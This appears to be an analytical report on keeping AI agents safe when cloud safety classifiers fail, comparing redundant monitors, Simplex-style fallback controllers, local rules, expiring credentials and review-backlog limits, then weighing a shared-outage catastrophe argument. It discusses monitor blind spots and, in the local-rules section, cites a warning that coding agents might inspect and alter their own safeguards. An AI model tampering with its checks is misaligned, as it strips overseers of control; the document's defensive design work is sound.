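Requiring both to block protects less well than a single classifier, and makes sense only where a false block costs far more than a miss. At the earlier cost of $5 per blocked payment, letting either block is cheaper whenever the expected loss from an unchecked action is more than about 12 cents. The expected loss was $2 for a routine payment, so requiring both to block would suit stock queries at most.

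If either classifier can block a payment and a missing answer counts as a block, an outage in either one stops all payments. With each classifier down 0.1% of the time and a tenth of that downtime shared, payments would stop for nearly 17 hours a year, compared with about nine hours with a single classifier. The wholesaler could instead let the working classifier decide alone and hold payments only when both are down, which would happen for about 53 minutes a year. The share of frauds missed would then rise by less than 0.02 percentage points over the year, provided fraudsters don't wait for outages. The wholesaler could still require answers from both classifiers for payments to new bank accounts.

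The extra false blocks make the benefit harder to judge, because the company could also have caught more fraud by making one classifier stricter. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven safety monitors in all 21 possible pairs. In fifteen pairs, both monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Karne also tested pairs that flagged a request if either monitor did. When pairs and single monitors had the same 1% limit on false alarms, none of these pairs beat the best single monitor. All seven monitors judged the same requests, so the result may not apply to safeguards that look at different evidence.

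A rule can count the different sources of evidence behind votes instead of the votes themselves. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) compared the two approaches on payment approvals. At equal safety, requiring approvals based on at least two different sources of evidence blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4%.

The wholesaler could require one approval from a classifier that reads the invoice and another from a check against its supplier records. An outage of either would then stop payments. A third source, such as a phone call to the supplier, would let payments continue when one of the others is down, but only as fast as reviewers could make the calls.

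## Backups that work when the safeguard is gone

All of the wholesaler's classifiers will sometimes be unavailable at once, no matter how many it buys. The company can decide beforehand what its agent may do during those outages, and enforce the limit with a mechanism simple enough to keep working.

### A simple controller that takes over

Engineers who build drones and aircraft have a similar problem, because the controller that flies best may be too complex to verify. The Simplex architecture pairs this controller with a simple one that performs worse but that engineers can show to be safe. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes this design on a drone. Both controllers read the sensors and compute a command. A decision module normally passes on the complex controller's command, but switches to the safety controller if it detects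 a fault or an attack. The safety controller has few functions, so engineers can test it exhaustively.

The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 metres a second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and the decision module checks its position every half-second. Braking takes 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2 metres, and the robot may travel another metre before the next check, so the module must switch to the simple controller once a wall is within 3 metres.

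In the traditional design, once the simple controller took over, it kept control permanently. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, added a way to switch back and retrained the neural controller while the system ran. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows the switch back only when the system is safe and stable. Verifying the backup takes further work, but Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that checks made during operation can replace it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an approach of this kind, in which the system can return at any time to the last safe path it computed.

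*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers don't have to do the same job. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that using different algorithms or sensors reduces shared failures.

Simplex switches away from a complex controller when it misbehaves, but a missing classifier can trigger the same switch. The wholesaler could write a simple reordering program without a language model. When stock of a listed item falls below a set level, the program orders a fixed quantity from the contracted supplier at the contract price. It cannot write emails, add suppliers or change bank accounts. If it takes over whenever the classifier stops responding, hospitals keep getting gloves, and the company loses only the ability to negotiate, make substitutions and handle unusual orders.

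However, the program has no proof of safety, because nobody has a formula for a safe purchase comparable to a robot's distance from a wall. The program also reads the same stock database as the agent, so a false stock level would cause errors in both. The handover could cause errors too. If the agent has placed an order but not yet recorded it, the program may place it again.

### A small check on the agent's own machine

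The wholesaler could instead keep the agent running and put a few fixed rules in the software around it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes two such checks on coding agents inside AI companies. An allowlist permits only approved types of command, and a sandbox limits what any program inside it can do, whatever the command. Neither needs a cloud classifier, so both can keep working when the classifier is down.

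Suppose the wholesaler's local rules apply whenever the classifier is down. They allow actions that only read data. They also allow orders and payments if a person has already confirmed the supplier's account, the amount is below $15,000, and the total for the hour is below $100,000. The software holds everything else, which comes to 100 of the agent's 1,000 actions an hour.

The table compares this with a second cloud classifier. Each classifier is down 0.1% of the time, and a tenth of that downtime is shared (a beta factor of 10%).

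| Design | Actions per year with no check | Actions per year checked only by local rules | Actions per year held |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, fails open | 8,760 | 0 | 0 |
| One classifier, fails closed | 0 | 0 | 8,760 |
| Two classifiers, fail open when both are down | 880 | 0 | 0 |
| Two classifiers, fail closed when both are down | 0 | 0 | 880 |
| One classifier plus local rules | 0 | 7,880 | 880 |
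| Two classifiers plus local rules | 0 | 790 | 90 |

One classifier with local rules holds about as many actions as two classifiers that fail closed. In general, the local rules disrupt less work if the share of actions they hold is smaller than beta. They also need far fewer resources to run than a second classifier.

They may catch less fraud, though. The supplier-records check in the earlier example missed 17% of frauds, and the local rules might miss about as many. Of 100,000 attempted frauds spread evenly over many years, 100 would fall within the classifier's outages, and at that rate 17 of those would get past the local rules. With two classifiers that fail open, about 25 would get through: 15 that the second classifier misses and ten that arrive while both are down. If fraudsters managed to time 5,000 attempts to a joint outage, all 5,000 would run unchecked, whereas the local rules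 would let through about 850. The hourly limit would also cap the total loss, even if the other rules failed completely.

Local rules still need data, so if the outage also cuts off the instruction store, payments have to stop once the suspended-supplier list passes its 15-minute limit. The agent might also tamper with rules on its own machine. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's warning that its internal coding agents can inspect the code of their safeguards and might try to change it. The wholesaler should run the rules under an account that the agent cannot edit, and ask its bank to enforce the hourly limit. The agent would then be partly self-sufficient, like the nodes in the network models, but would still have a safeguard.

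### Permissions that expire unless someone renews them

An overseer who has lost contact with an agent cannot order it to stop. An expiring permission avoids this problem, because the agent loses its authority unless the overseer keeps renewing it. The wholesaler already uses this approach by holding payments unless a test has passed in the last ten minutes.

Suppose a supervising program gives the agent a payment credential that lasts ten minutes and replaces it every five. If the supervisor fails, the agent can keep making payments for another five to ten minutes, during which it takes about 125 actions of all kinds on average. Both figures are the same whether the outage lasts an hour or a week, even if nobody notices. This protection disappears if a simple timer renews the credential, because the timer may keep running after the supervisor has stopped checking anything. Each renewal should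 require fresh evidence that the supervisor still works, such as a blocked test payment.

Expiring permissions cause extra stoppages. With these settings, an interruption of less than five minutes never stops payments, and one of more than ten minutes always does. Shorter permissions reduce exposure, but more brief faults then cause stoppages. If many agents renew through one service, its failure stops them all. That is acceptable for payments but dangerous for robotaxis in traffic. When a robotaxi's permission expires, the car should be blocked from starting new trips but still able to finish its current one and park.

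Carlucci and colleagues list several ways a stop command or permission change can fail. A system may keep using a credential from before the change. A program may have started other programs that keep running after it stops, or shutting it down may require its own code to respond. An expiry date avoids these problems only if someone other than the agent enforces it, so the bank should reject an expired credential whatever the agent's software does.

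A guide by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends that a system be able to shut itself down if it raises an alert and the people responsible don't respond within a time considered safe.

### Slowing down when oversight falls behind

An overseer can also be working but too slow. Carlucci and colleagues studied this with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for accidents caused by poor control as well as by broken parts. They modeled a generic AI company from public documents, so they identified possible hazards but did not confirm that any company has them.

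One of their eight hazards is an AI system that acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. They derive three constraints from it:

- Detection and intervention must be fast enough for every safety-relevant action.
- If oversight falls behind, the system must notice, and then slow the AI down or hold its outputs until oversight catches up.
- If harm has already occurred, the company must halt the AI, audit everything it did during the gap, repair the damage and change the design before restarting it.

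As worded, the first constraint compares a delay with a "velocity", which makes no literal sense. A reasonable reading is that the check must finish before the action takes effect, or at least before it becomes irreversible.

Some current monitoring falls short of that. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that it reviews its internal coding agents after a delay of about 30 minutes, which is long enough for the wholesaler's agent to take 500 actions. They add that OpenAI and Anthropic both say this monitoring happens after a session ends, so a warning may arrive after the company has merged the code.

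A limit on the number of actions awaiting review would slow an agent automatically. If at most *B* actions may wait and each review takes time *D*, the agent can take no more than *B*/*D* actions per unit of time. The table shows this maximum rate for a limit of 50.

| Review delay | Fastest the agent can work |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 1,000 actions an hour |
| 30 minutes | 100 actions an hour |
| 2 hours | 25 actions an hour |
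| No reviews at all | Stops after 50 actions |

This limit keeps exposure to at most 50 actions, and nobody has to decide whether a slow reviewer counts as an outage. A similar limit on robotaxis waiting for answers could have held back new trips in San Francisco well before Waymo suspended its service. But such limits slow work in proportion to the delay. The wholesaler can reduce the slowdown by counting only actions that change something, so that the agent can keep reading stock levels freely. It should also count dollars, because one action might submit a file of 200 payments.

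The limit may also rise gradually. Carlucci and colleagues describe how permission exceptions can accumulate and rules that never catch anything can disappear, while review capacity fails to keep up with a growing workload. Each change may be sensible by itself, but pressure to work faster pushes them all toward weaker oversight.

### Spare capacity for a surge

If a safeguard fails when too many requests arrive at once, its operator can keep capacity in reserve. The right amount depends mainly on how many customers will need that reserve at the same time.

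Suppose a backup supplier has 100 customers of equal size, and each customer's main classifier is down 0.1% of the time. If those outages are independent, an average of only 0.1 customers need the backup at any moment, and a supplier with capacity for three would fall short for only about two minutes a year. But if 60 of the customers use the same main classifier, all 60 need the backup at once whenever it fails. Average demand is unchanged, but the supplier now needs 20 times as much capacity.

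Most of that capacity would be used for only about nine hours a year. A cheaper plan is to reserve capacity only for payments and orders. If these make up a tenth of all requests, the supplier could cover them for all 60 customers with the capacity needed to serve six customers fully. The remaining requests would need local rules or would have to wait.

Waymo's update about blacked-out districts instead reduces the number of requests. Both approaches depend on a forecast of demand. Capacity that is enough when a classifier fails may be too small if a wave of fraud arrives during the same outage, or if every client sends each request three times.

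### Whether the backup starts

All of these designs assume that the backup takes over when the main safeguard fails. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) gives reason to doubt this. The study used news stories and companies' own reports to examine 597 unplanned outages at 32 popular internet services between 2009 and 2015. These outages happened despite widespread redundancy. But successful switchovers rarely make the news, so the study can't show how often switchovers fail.

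A switchover can go wrong at several points. The software may not detect that the main component has failed, especially if that component is slow but still running. The switch may send traffic to the wrong place, or the backup may lack a current password or enough capacity. At FirstEnergy in 2003, the alarm program transferred to the backup server but was still frozen afterward.

Recovery also often fails in public reports about AI agents. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) examined reports on 50 systems that run agents and found 128 accounts of a recovery mechanism in use. The mechanism fully recovered the run in 19 cases, partly recovered it in 54 and failed in 45. The outcome was unclear in the other ten. Mechanisms that restore an earlier state did worst. Resuming from a saved checkpoint fully worked in one of 27 reports, and undoing changes in one of 15. Some sessions resumed without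 their settings, which could be dangerous if those settings included the safeguard. Human approval recovered the run in seven cases and failed in nine. Logs did best, with seven recoveries and no outright failures in 25 reports, because operators could use them to find and repair the fault. These reports also come mostly from people who had trouble, so they are better evidence of how recovery fails than of how often.

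Even a modest rate of failed starts can substantially increase the time when both classifiers are down. With two classifiers and a beta of 10%, the wholesaler expected 53 minutes of this a year. If the backup also fails to start in one of 20 cases when it should be available, the total rises to about 77 minutes. If it fails in one of five, the total is nearly 148.

Engineers can measure this by disabling a component on purpose and watching what happens. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026) uses a standard set of such tests for an AI system, including delayed responses and missing data. Each test records whether the safety limits took effect, whether the problem reached a person and whether the system could undo its changes.

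The wholesaler could cut its agent off from the main classifier on a quiet morning with staff watching. A fake payment to an unconfirmed account should still fail, and a routine payment should go through. Staff should receive an alert, and the agent should return to the main classifier without repeating any orders. On another day, the engineers should delay the classifier's answers by ten seconds, because a slow classifier may not trigger the switch to the backup as an outage would. The company should hold real payments during these tests so that a failed test doesn't cause a real loss.

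A few successful rehearsals are weak evidence that a backup works. After 12 successes in a row, its failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. After 52, the upper limit is about 6%. Sending 5% of ordinary checks to the backup would test it about 1,200 times a day, though this would not show whether it can handle the full load.

The people who would start a fallback need to rehearse it too. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI companies' public documents describe an ability to pause a model or fall back to a weaker, more trusted one, but do not name anyone responsible for doing so. Such a person may exist inside the companies. If not, a working fallback could go unused because starting it is nobody's job.

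### Whether more layers make things worse

Each backup adds software that can fail, and recovery software may be especially risky because it runs when a system is already malfunctioning. In *Failure Recovery*, Guo, McDirmid and colleagues warn that faulty recovery can spread a small failure from machine to machine until an entire cloud service goes down. They argue that recovery should above all do no harm. Communications of the ACM's *Beyond Downtime*, written after a Google Cloud outage in June 2025, accepts that redundancy adds complexity and cost, but concludes that continuity is worth it for many global companies.

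The wholesaler can estimate when the objection holds. Adding a second classifier reduces the share of time with no working classifier from about 0.1% to 0.01%. But every request now passes through new software that chooses between the two classifiers. If that software is down more than about 0.09% of the time, the company would have been better off with one classifier.

Some evidence suggests that redundancy usually helps. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) found that services people use directly fail less often than the infrastructure beneath them, probably because the services tolerate faults. Other differences between the services could explain part of this.

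The objection is strongest against backups that move data, restore old states or redirect large amounts of traffic, and weaker against a rule that can only refuse a payment or a credential that expires. Such rules and credentials can stop useful work by mistake, but they can't spread a bad state to other machines, and engineers can test nearly everything they do. The wholesaler should therefore start with local rules and expiring credentials, and add a second classifier if the remaining stoppages cost enough to justify it.

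### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". Providers may achieve this robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backups or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require redundancy. A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when something goes wrong.

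These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Most high-risk systems already in use by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The wholesaler's purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk.

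No European standard yet turns the paragraph into specific requirements. In December 2025, AESIA expected the draft prEN 18229-2 to become the main standard for accuracy and robustness. Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2025), listed the same draft with comments closing on 6 January 2026. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government publication, listed Part 2 under transparency instead and included no robustness standard among the major European ones. DIN, the German standards body, shows a new Part 5 on robustness in its entry for *AI trustworthiness framework*. Work on Part 5 began as a project on 4 August 2026, less than 16 months before the first deadline. Late standards were one of the EU's reasons for the postponement.

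The content of a future standard is also uncertain. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) describes the Act's robustness provisions as insufficiently specified and expresses doubt about how much detail the standards will add. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) fills the gap with checks from other manuals, such as whether redundant components exist and whether the system can transfer control to a person. A company could pass both of these checks with two classifiers in the same failure domain and a reviewer who has 3.6 seconds for each action.

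A provider that builds on another company's model may also struggle to find out what its backups share. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that this provider is responsible for the finished system's compliance, even though it may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's maker.

AESIA's guide shows how easily redundancy can be reduced to keeping a service available. Its example is a system that helps police detect false reports, with copies in several data centres so that people can file complaints at any time. Those copies would not stop the system from running without its safeguard. The guide's advice on automatic shutdown addresses that danger more directly, but the guide is not legally binding.

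## Could one shared outage cause a catastrophe?

At its worst, an outage of the wholesaler's classifier would lose the company money and leave some hospitals short of gloves. A larger worry is that thousands of AI systems, some with far more power to do damage, could lose their safeguards in the same hour. The argument that this could end in catastrophe has five premises:

1. Many consequential AI systems will rely on a few shared safeguard services.
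2. Those services can fail together.
3. Some of the systems that depend on them will keep acting.
4. Serious danger will arise during the gap.
5. People will not restore protection or stop the systems in time.

None of these five conditions is absurd, but a catastrophe needs all of them to hold in the same event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that evidence for one step of such a pathway doesn't automatically support the rest.

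*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) counts harm as severe if a single incident causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Here, "catastrophe" means harm on at least that scale caused by AI systems acting without their safeguards. Human extinction would be a much bigger claim, because people live in so many places and circumstances that even an unprecedented global disaster wouldn't automatically kill everyone.

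### How concentrated the providers are

There seem to be no public figures on how many AI systems share a guardrail supplier. The available evidence is about the cloud companies and model makers whose services guardrails often use, and the best of it comes from finance.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded. The table compares the survey's 2026 results, as reported by DIGIT and in Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026), with those of the 2024 edition.

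| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all AI systems that come from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Share of the systems firms rate most important that come from third parties | 35% | 53% |
| Three largest providers' share of reported cloud services | 73% | 79% |

Model providers were less concentrated than cloud providers, but the gap was narrowing. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) notes that the top three accounted for 44% of the model providers that UK firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. The regulators caution that the two surveys had different respondents and scope, so the trend is rougher than these figures suggest.

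The pattern is similar worldwide. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 628 organisations and found that three cloud companies serve more than 80% of the financial industry. According to The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026), 76% of financial firms use OpenAI's models, which the Cambridge report calls a "notable critical third-party risk consideration".

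But 57% of the same firms use Google's models and 35% use Anthropic's, so many already have more than one supplier. They may still be unable to switch in an emergency, because a bank may use one model to write code and another to answer customers. Two models may also run in the same cloud, so one outage could stop both.

The UK Treasury has designated four cloud providers as critical to the financial system: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. It has not designated OpenAI or Anthropic. Regulators were due to start overseeing the four providers' resilience in July 2026. Wraight quotes the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, as saying that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system" when thousands of firms share a provider.

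All of this is indirect evidence about safeguards. A bank that rents servers from Amazon can run its own guardrail on them, so an outage at a guardrail supplier would not affect it. It can also download an open-weight model, whose internal parameters are public, and run it in its own building. The Financial Stability Board says such models can reduce dependence on particular providers, though in 2025 it found that firms used proprietary models more widely. It is fairly clear that many AI systems share a few clouds, but much less clear that they share a few safeguards. Regulators could find out by asking firms in the next survey who supplies the check on each agent and where that check runs.

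### Whether shared safeguards fail together

The clearest precedent, which did not involve AI, came on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update. The update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and disabled a safeguard shared by customers around the world. Estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more.

AI suppliers also change their products without waiting for customers. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion of how little control firms may have over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice. A bank without that control can't wait for others to try an update first.

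However, joint failures of AI services have so far been partial. Even on the morning in September 2026 when Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages, Gemini and at least one Claude model seem to have stayed up. Suppliers can also release changes in stages, as Cloudflare now does. These are good reasons to expect most joint failures to be small, but weaker reasons to expect no large one within ten years. The premise that a large one will happen in that time is probably the best supported of the five.

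### Which systems would keep acting

Thousands of companies will choose how their agents respond when a safeguard is missing, and some will let the agents carry on. At least one guardrail vendor, TrueFoundry, recommends a setting that lets requests through when the guardrail breaks. Other companies will choose to block requests, but their agents will carry on anyway if the failure goes undetected.

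The harder part is showing that these will include systems that can do great damage. In the UK survey, 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents:

| Type of agent | Firms that use it |
|---|---|
| Supports decisions that people make | 80% |
| Acts within predefined rules | 46% |
| Needs a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Starts and completes actions with little human involvement | 2% |

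An agent that needs approval will usually wait if the approver is unavailable. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Firms that give agents such powers presumably plan more carefully for outages than firms whose agents sort emails.

A large outage is also likely to stop many agents along with their safeguards. For example, CrowdStrike's update crashed the computers it was meant to protect, so they did nothing. The worrying systems are those with real authority that run in one place and have their safeguard in another. There may not be many such systems yet.

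### How danger could coincide with the gap

A shared outage is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through bad luck alone. Suppose that about once a year, one of the systems sharing a safeguard is briefly in a situation where only that safeguard prevents a catastrophe. The chance that this situation arises during a given six-hour outage is 6 divided by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, or about 0.07%. The chance of an overlap rises to about 2% if the situation lasts a week, since it can begin up to a week before the outage and still be going on.

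A catastrophe depends much less on coincidence if one shock both raises the danger and removes the safeguards. The San Francisco blackout did both on a small scale, and a financial panic could do both on a larger one. In a panic, agents would be moving unusual amounts of money while a surge of requests overloaded the services that check them.

According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is worried that autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if every system worked as intended.

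There is little evidence that a shared outage has caused a catastrophe. In 2025, the Financial Stability Board found little empirical evidence that AI systems acting alike had affected markets. It cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that found a link between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices. An outage at one AI company can apparently affect financial markets, but the effects found so far fall well short of endangering them.

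An attacker could avoid relying on luck by preparing in advance and waiting for an outage. But nobody knows when the next large outage will come or how long it will last, and a long wait gives the authorities more time to discover the plan. Someone able to cause a catastrophe may also be able to do it without an outage. An outage makes the most difference for attackers whom the safeguards would otherwise have stopped, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

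### Whether people could stop it in time

Software can do a lot of damage before anyone stops it. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute. At that rate, its losses would have passed $1 billion after about an hour and 40 minutes. Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 and Anthropic's in September 2026 both lasted longer.

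Firms may also struggle to work out what has gone wrong. Only 24% of respondents to the UK survey reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. Only about half reported ongoing monitoring. Members of the Bank's AI Consortium also discussed the problem that a few providers hold much of the computing capacity and expertise firms would need in a disruption. If hundreds of firms called the same specialists at once, most would have to wait, much as San Francisco's dispatchers did.

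Prevention and recovery can also fail for the same reason. Sienicki and Sienicki model them separately but point out that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both.

However, people can prevent harm by stopping the systems that depend on a failed safeguard, which can be much quicker than restoring it. A bank can reject an agent's payments without knowing why its classifier is down, and credentials that expire automatically cut off an agent's access even if nobody notices the outage. Many harmful actions can also be reversed for a while. This premise is therefore most plausible for actions that are fast and hard to undo, in systems whose operators haven't prepared an independent way to stop them.

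### The sceptical case

The record so far supports the sceptics. The outages of 2025 and 2026 mostly stopped services, lasted hours, and caused delay more than injury. Even the robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan caused trouble by standing still. None of the outages described here led AI systems to act without their safeguards and cause anything close to a catastrophe. The nearest case is Knight Capital, which lost less than half the $1 billion threshold.

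Authorities who worry about future risks still describe the present as fairly safe. The Financial Policy Committee, for example, considers the use of AI agents in systemically important financial functions limited so far. Companies also learn from smaller failures. Waymo and Cloudflare both changed their systems after their outages, so the next one may do less damage.

A sceptic could also argue that the five premises describe the wrong danger. CrowdStrike's outage passed the $1 billion mark because computers stopped. If hospitals, banks and transport come to depend on AI agents, a shared outage that halts all of them could be worse than one that leaves them running unguarded for an afternoon. Making every agent fail closed would then increase the damage. This objection is serious, and it is another reason to prefer local rules that allow essential work to continue, rather than a blanket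 stop.

The usual reply to the sceptics is that past systems had less authority and more people on hand. Past outages aren't evidence of what unguarded agents would do with a bank's money if no agent had access to it. The record is also fairly short. Even 50 shared outages without a catastrophe would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a risk of up to about 6% per outage. That calculation assumes future outages will resemble past ones.

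The reply is reasonable, but it could be used to dismiss any reassuring record, so it needs evidence of its own. Several kinds would support it:

- Later surveys could show the 2% of firms with broadly autonomous agents rising quickly, especially for trades and payments.
- Companies could report how many agents each reviewer oversees, and how long a person takes to notice a missing safeguard.
- Incident reports could count the actions that agents took unguarded and the harm they did. If harm per action rose as agents gained authority, the reply would be right. If it stayed flat, the sceptics would have a much better case.
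- Researchers could remove safeguards in a simulation. In Project Logos, the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements already study AI agents that manage portfolios in simulated markets. Cutting off the agents' safeguards partway through a crash would test the reply without risking anyone's money.

The evidence so far is mostly expectation. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 52% of financial firms were adopting agents, though more than half of those were still running pilots, and 55% of firms named loss of human oversight as a risk. In the UK, 40% of respondents rated dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern today, and 63% expected it to be one within three years. The Financial Policy Committee wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority, which makes sense only if the past record is a poor guide to what more powerful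 agents will do.

### An illustrative calculation

Multiplying probabilities shows how the premises combine. The figures below are invented and cover ten years. Each probability assumes that everything in the rows above it has happened. The last column shows how the final result changes if that row's probability moves from its low to its high value while the others stay at their middle values.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Chance of catastrophe |
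|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many consequential systems share a few safeguards | 30% | 50% | 80% | 0.14% to 0.38% |
| Those safeguards fail together for six hours | 60% | 80% | 95% | 0.18% to 0.29% |
| Consequential systems keep acting | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.08% to 0.48% |
| Serious danger arises during the gap | 0.07% | 5% | 50% | 0.003% to 2.4% |
| People don't stop it in time | 20% | 40% | 80% | 0.12% to 0.48% |

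The middle values give

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0024,

or about one chance in 400 over the decade.

Doubling any one probability doubles the result, so the danger step affects the result most because it has the widest plausible range. Its low value is for a brief danger that arises by pure chance. The middle value would be right if one joint outage in 20 came from a shock that also created the danger. The high value would be right if there were an even chance that a capable attacker was waiting. Going from the low value to the high value raises the chance of catastrophe from about one in 30,000 to one in 40.

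Operators can't do much about shocks or attackers, but they can decide whether their own systems keep acting. If the probability that those systems keep acting fell from 30% to 10%, the total risk would fall by two-thirds, whatever the right figure for danger is.

The one in 400 estimate is too uncertain to use as a forecast. Setting every step to its low value gives about one in 400,000, and setting every step to its high value gives 18%. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numerical probability for their own, more extreme outcomes, which is sensible given how wide this range is.

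### Why the premises are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Someone picturing an outage on an ordinary day can easily estimate each one separately instead. The error can be large if the same crisis makes several steps more likely.

Suppose one year in 20 brings a crisis, such as a war or a major grid failure. For brevity, this example leaves out the steps about shared safeguards and about systems that keep acting.

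| | Ordinary year | Crisis year | Average over all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguards fail together | 10% | 80% | 13.5% |
| Serious danger arises during the outage | 1% | 50% | 3.45% |
| People don't stop it in time | 20% | 80% | 23% |
| All three | 0.02% | 32% | 1.6% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 0.11% a year, but the true average is 1.6%, about 15 times as high. Nearly 99% of the risk comes from the crisis years. An operator who tested the backups only in normal conditions would learn very little about how they perform in a crisis.

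Dependence between the steps can also lower the risk. The broadest outages may stop the agents too, and people may watch their systems more closely in a crisis or suspend them before anything fails. Treating the steps as independent would then overstate the risk.

Splitting an argument into steps biases the estimate downward, because an author can make almost any outcome look unlikely by describing it in enough detail. Five steps at 50% each give a total of about 3%, and ten give 0.1%. The one in 400 estimate also covers only one route to disaster. It leaves out the possibility that a single large company loses a safeguard it shares with nobody, or that a shared outage does its damage by stopping essential services.
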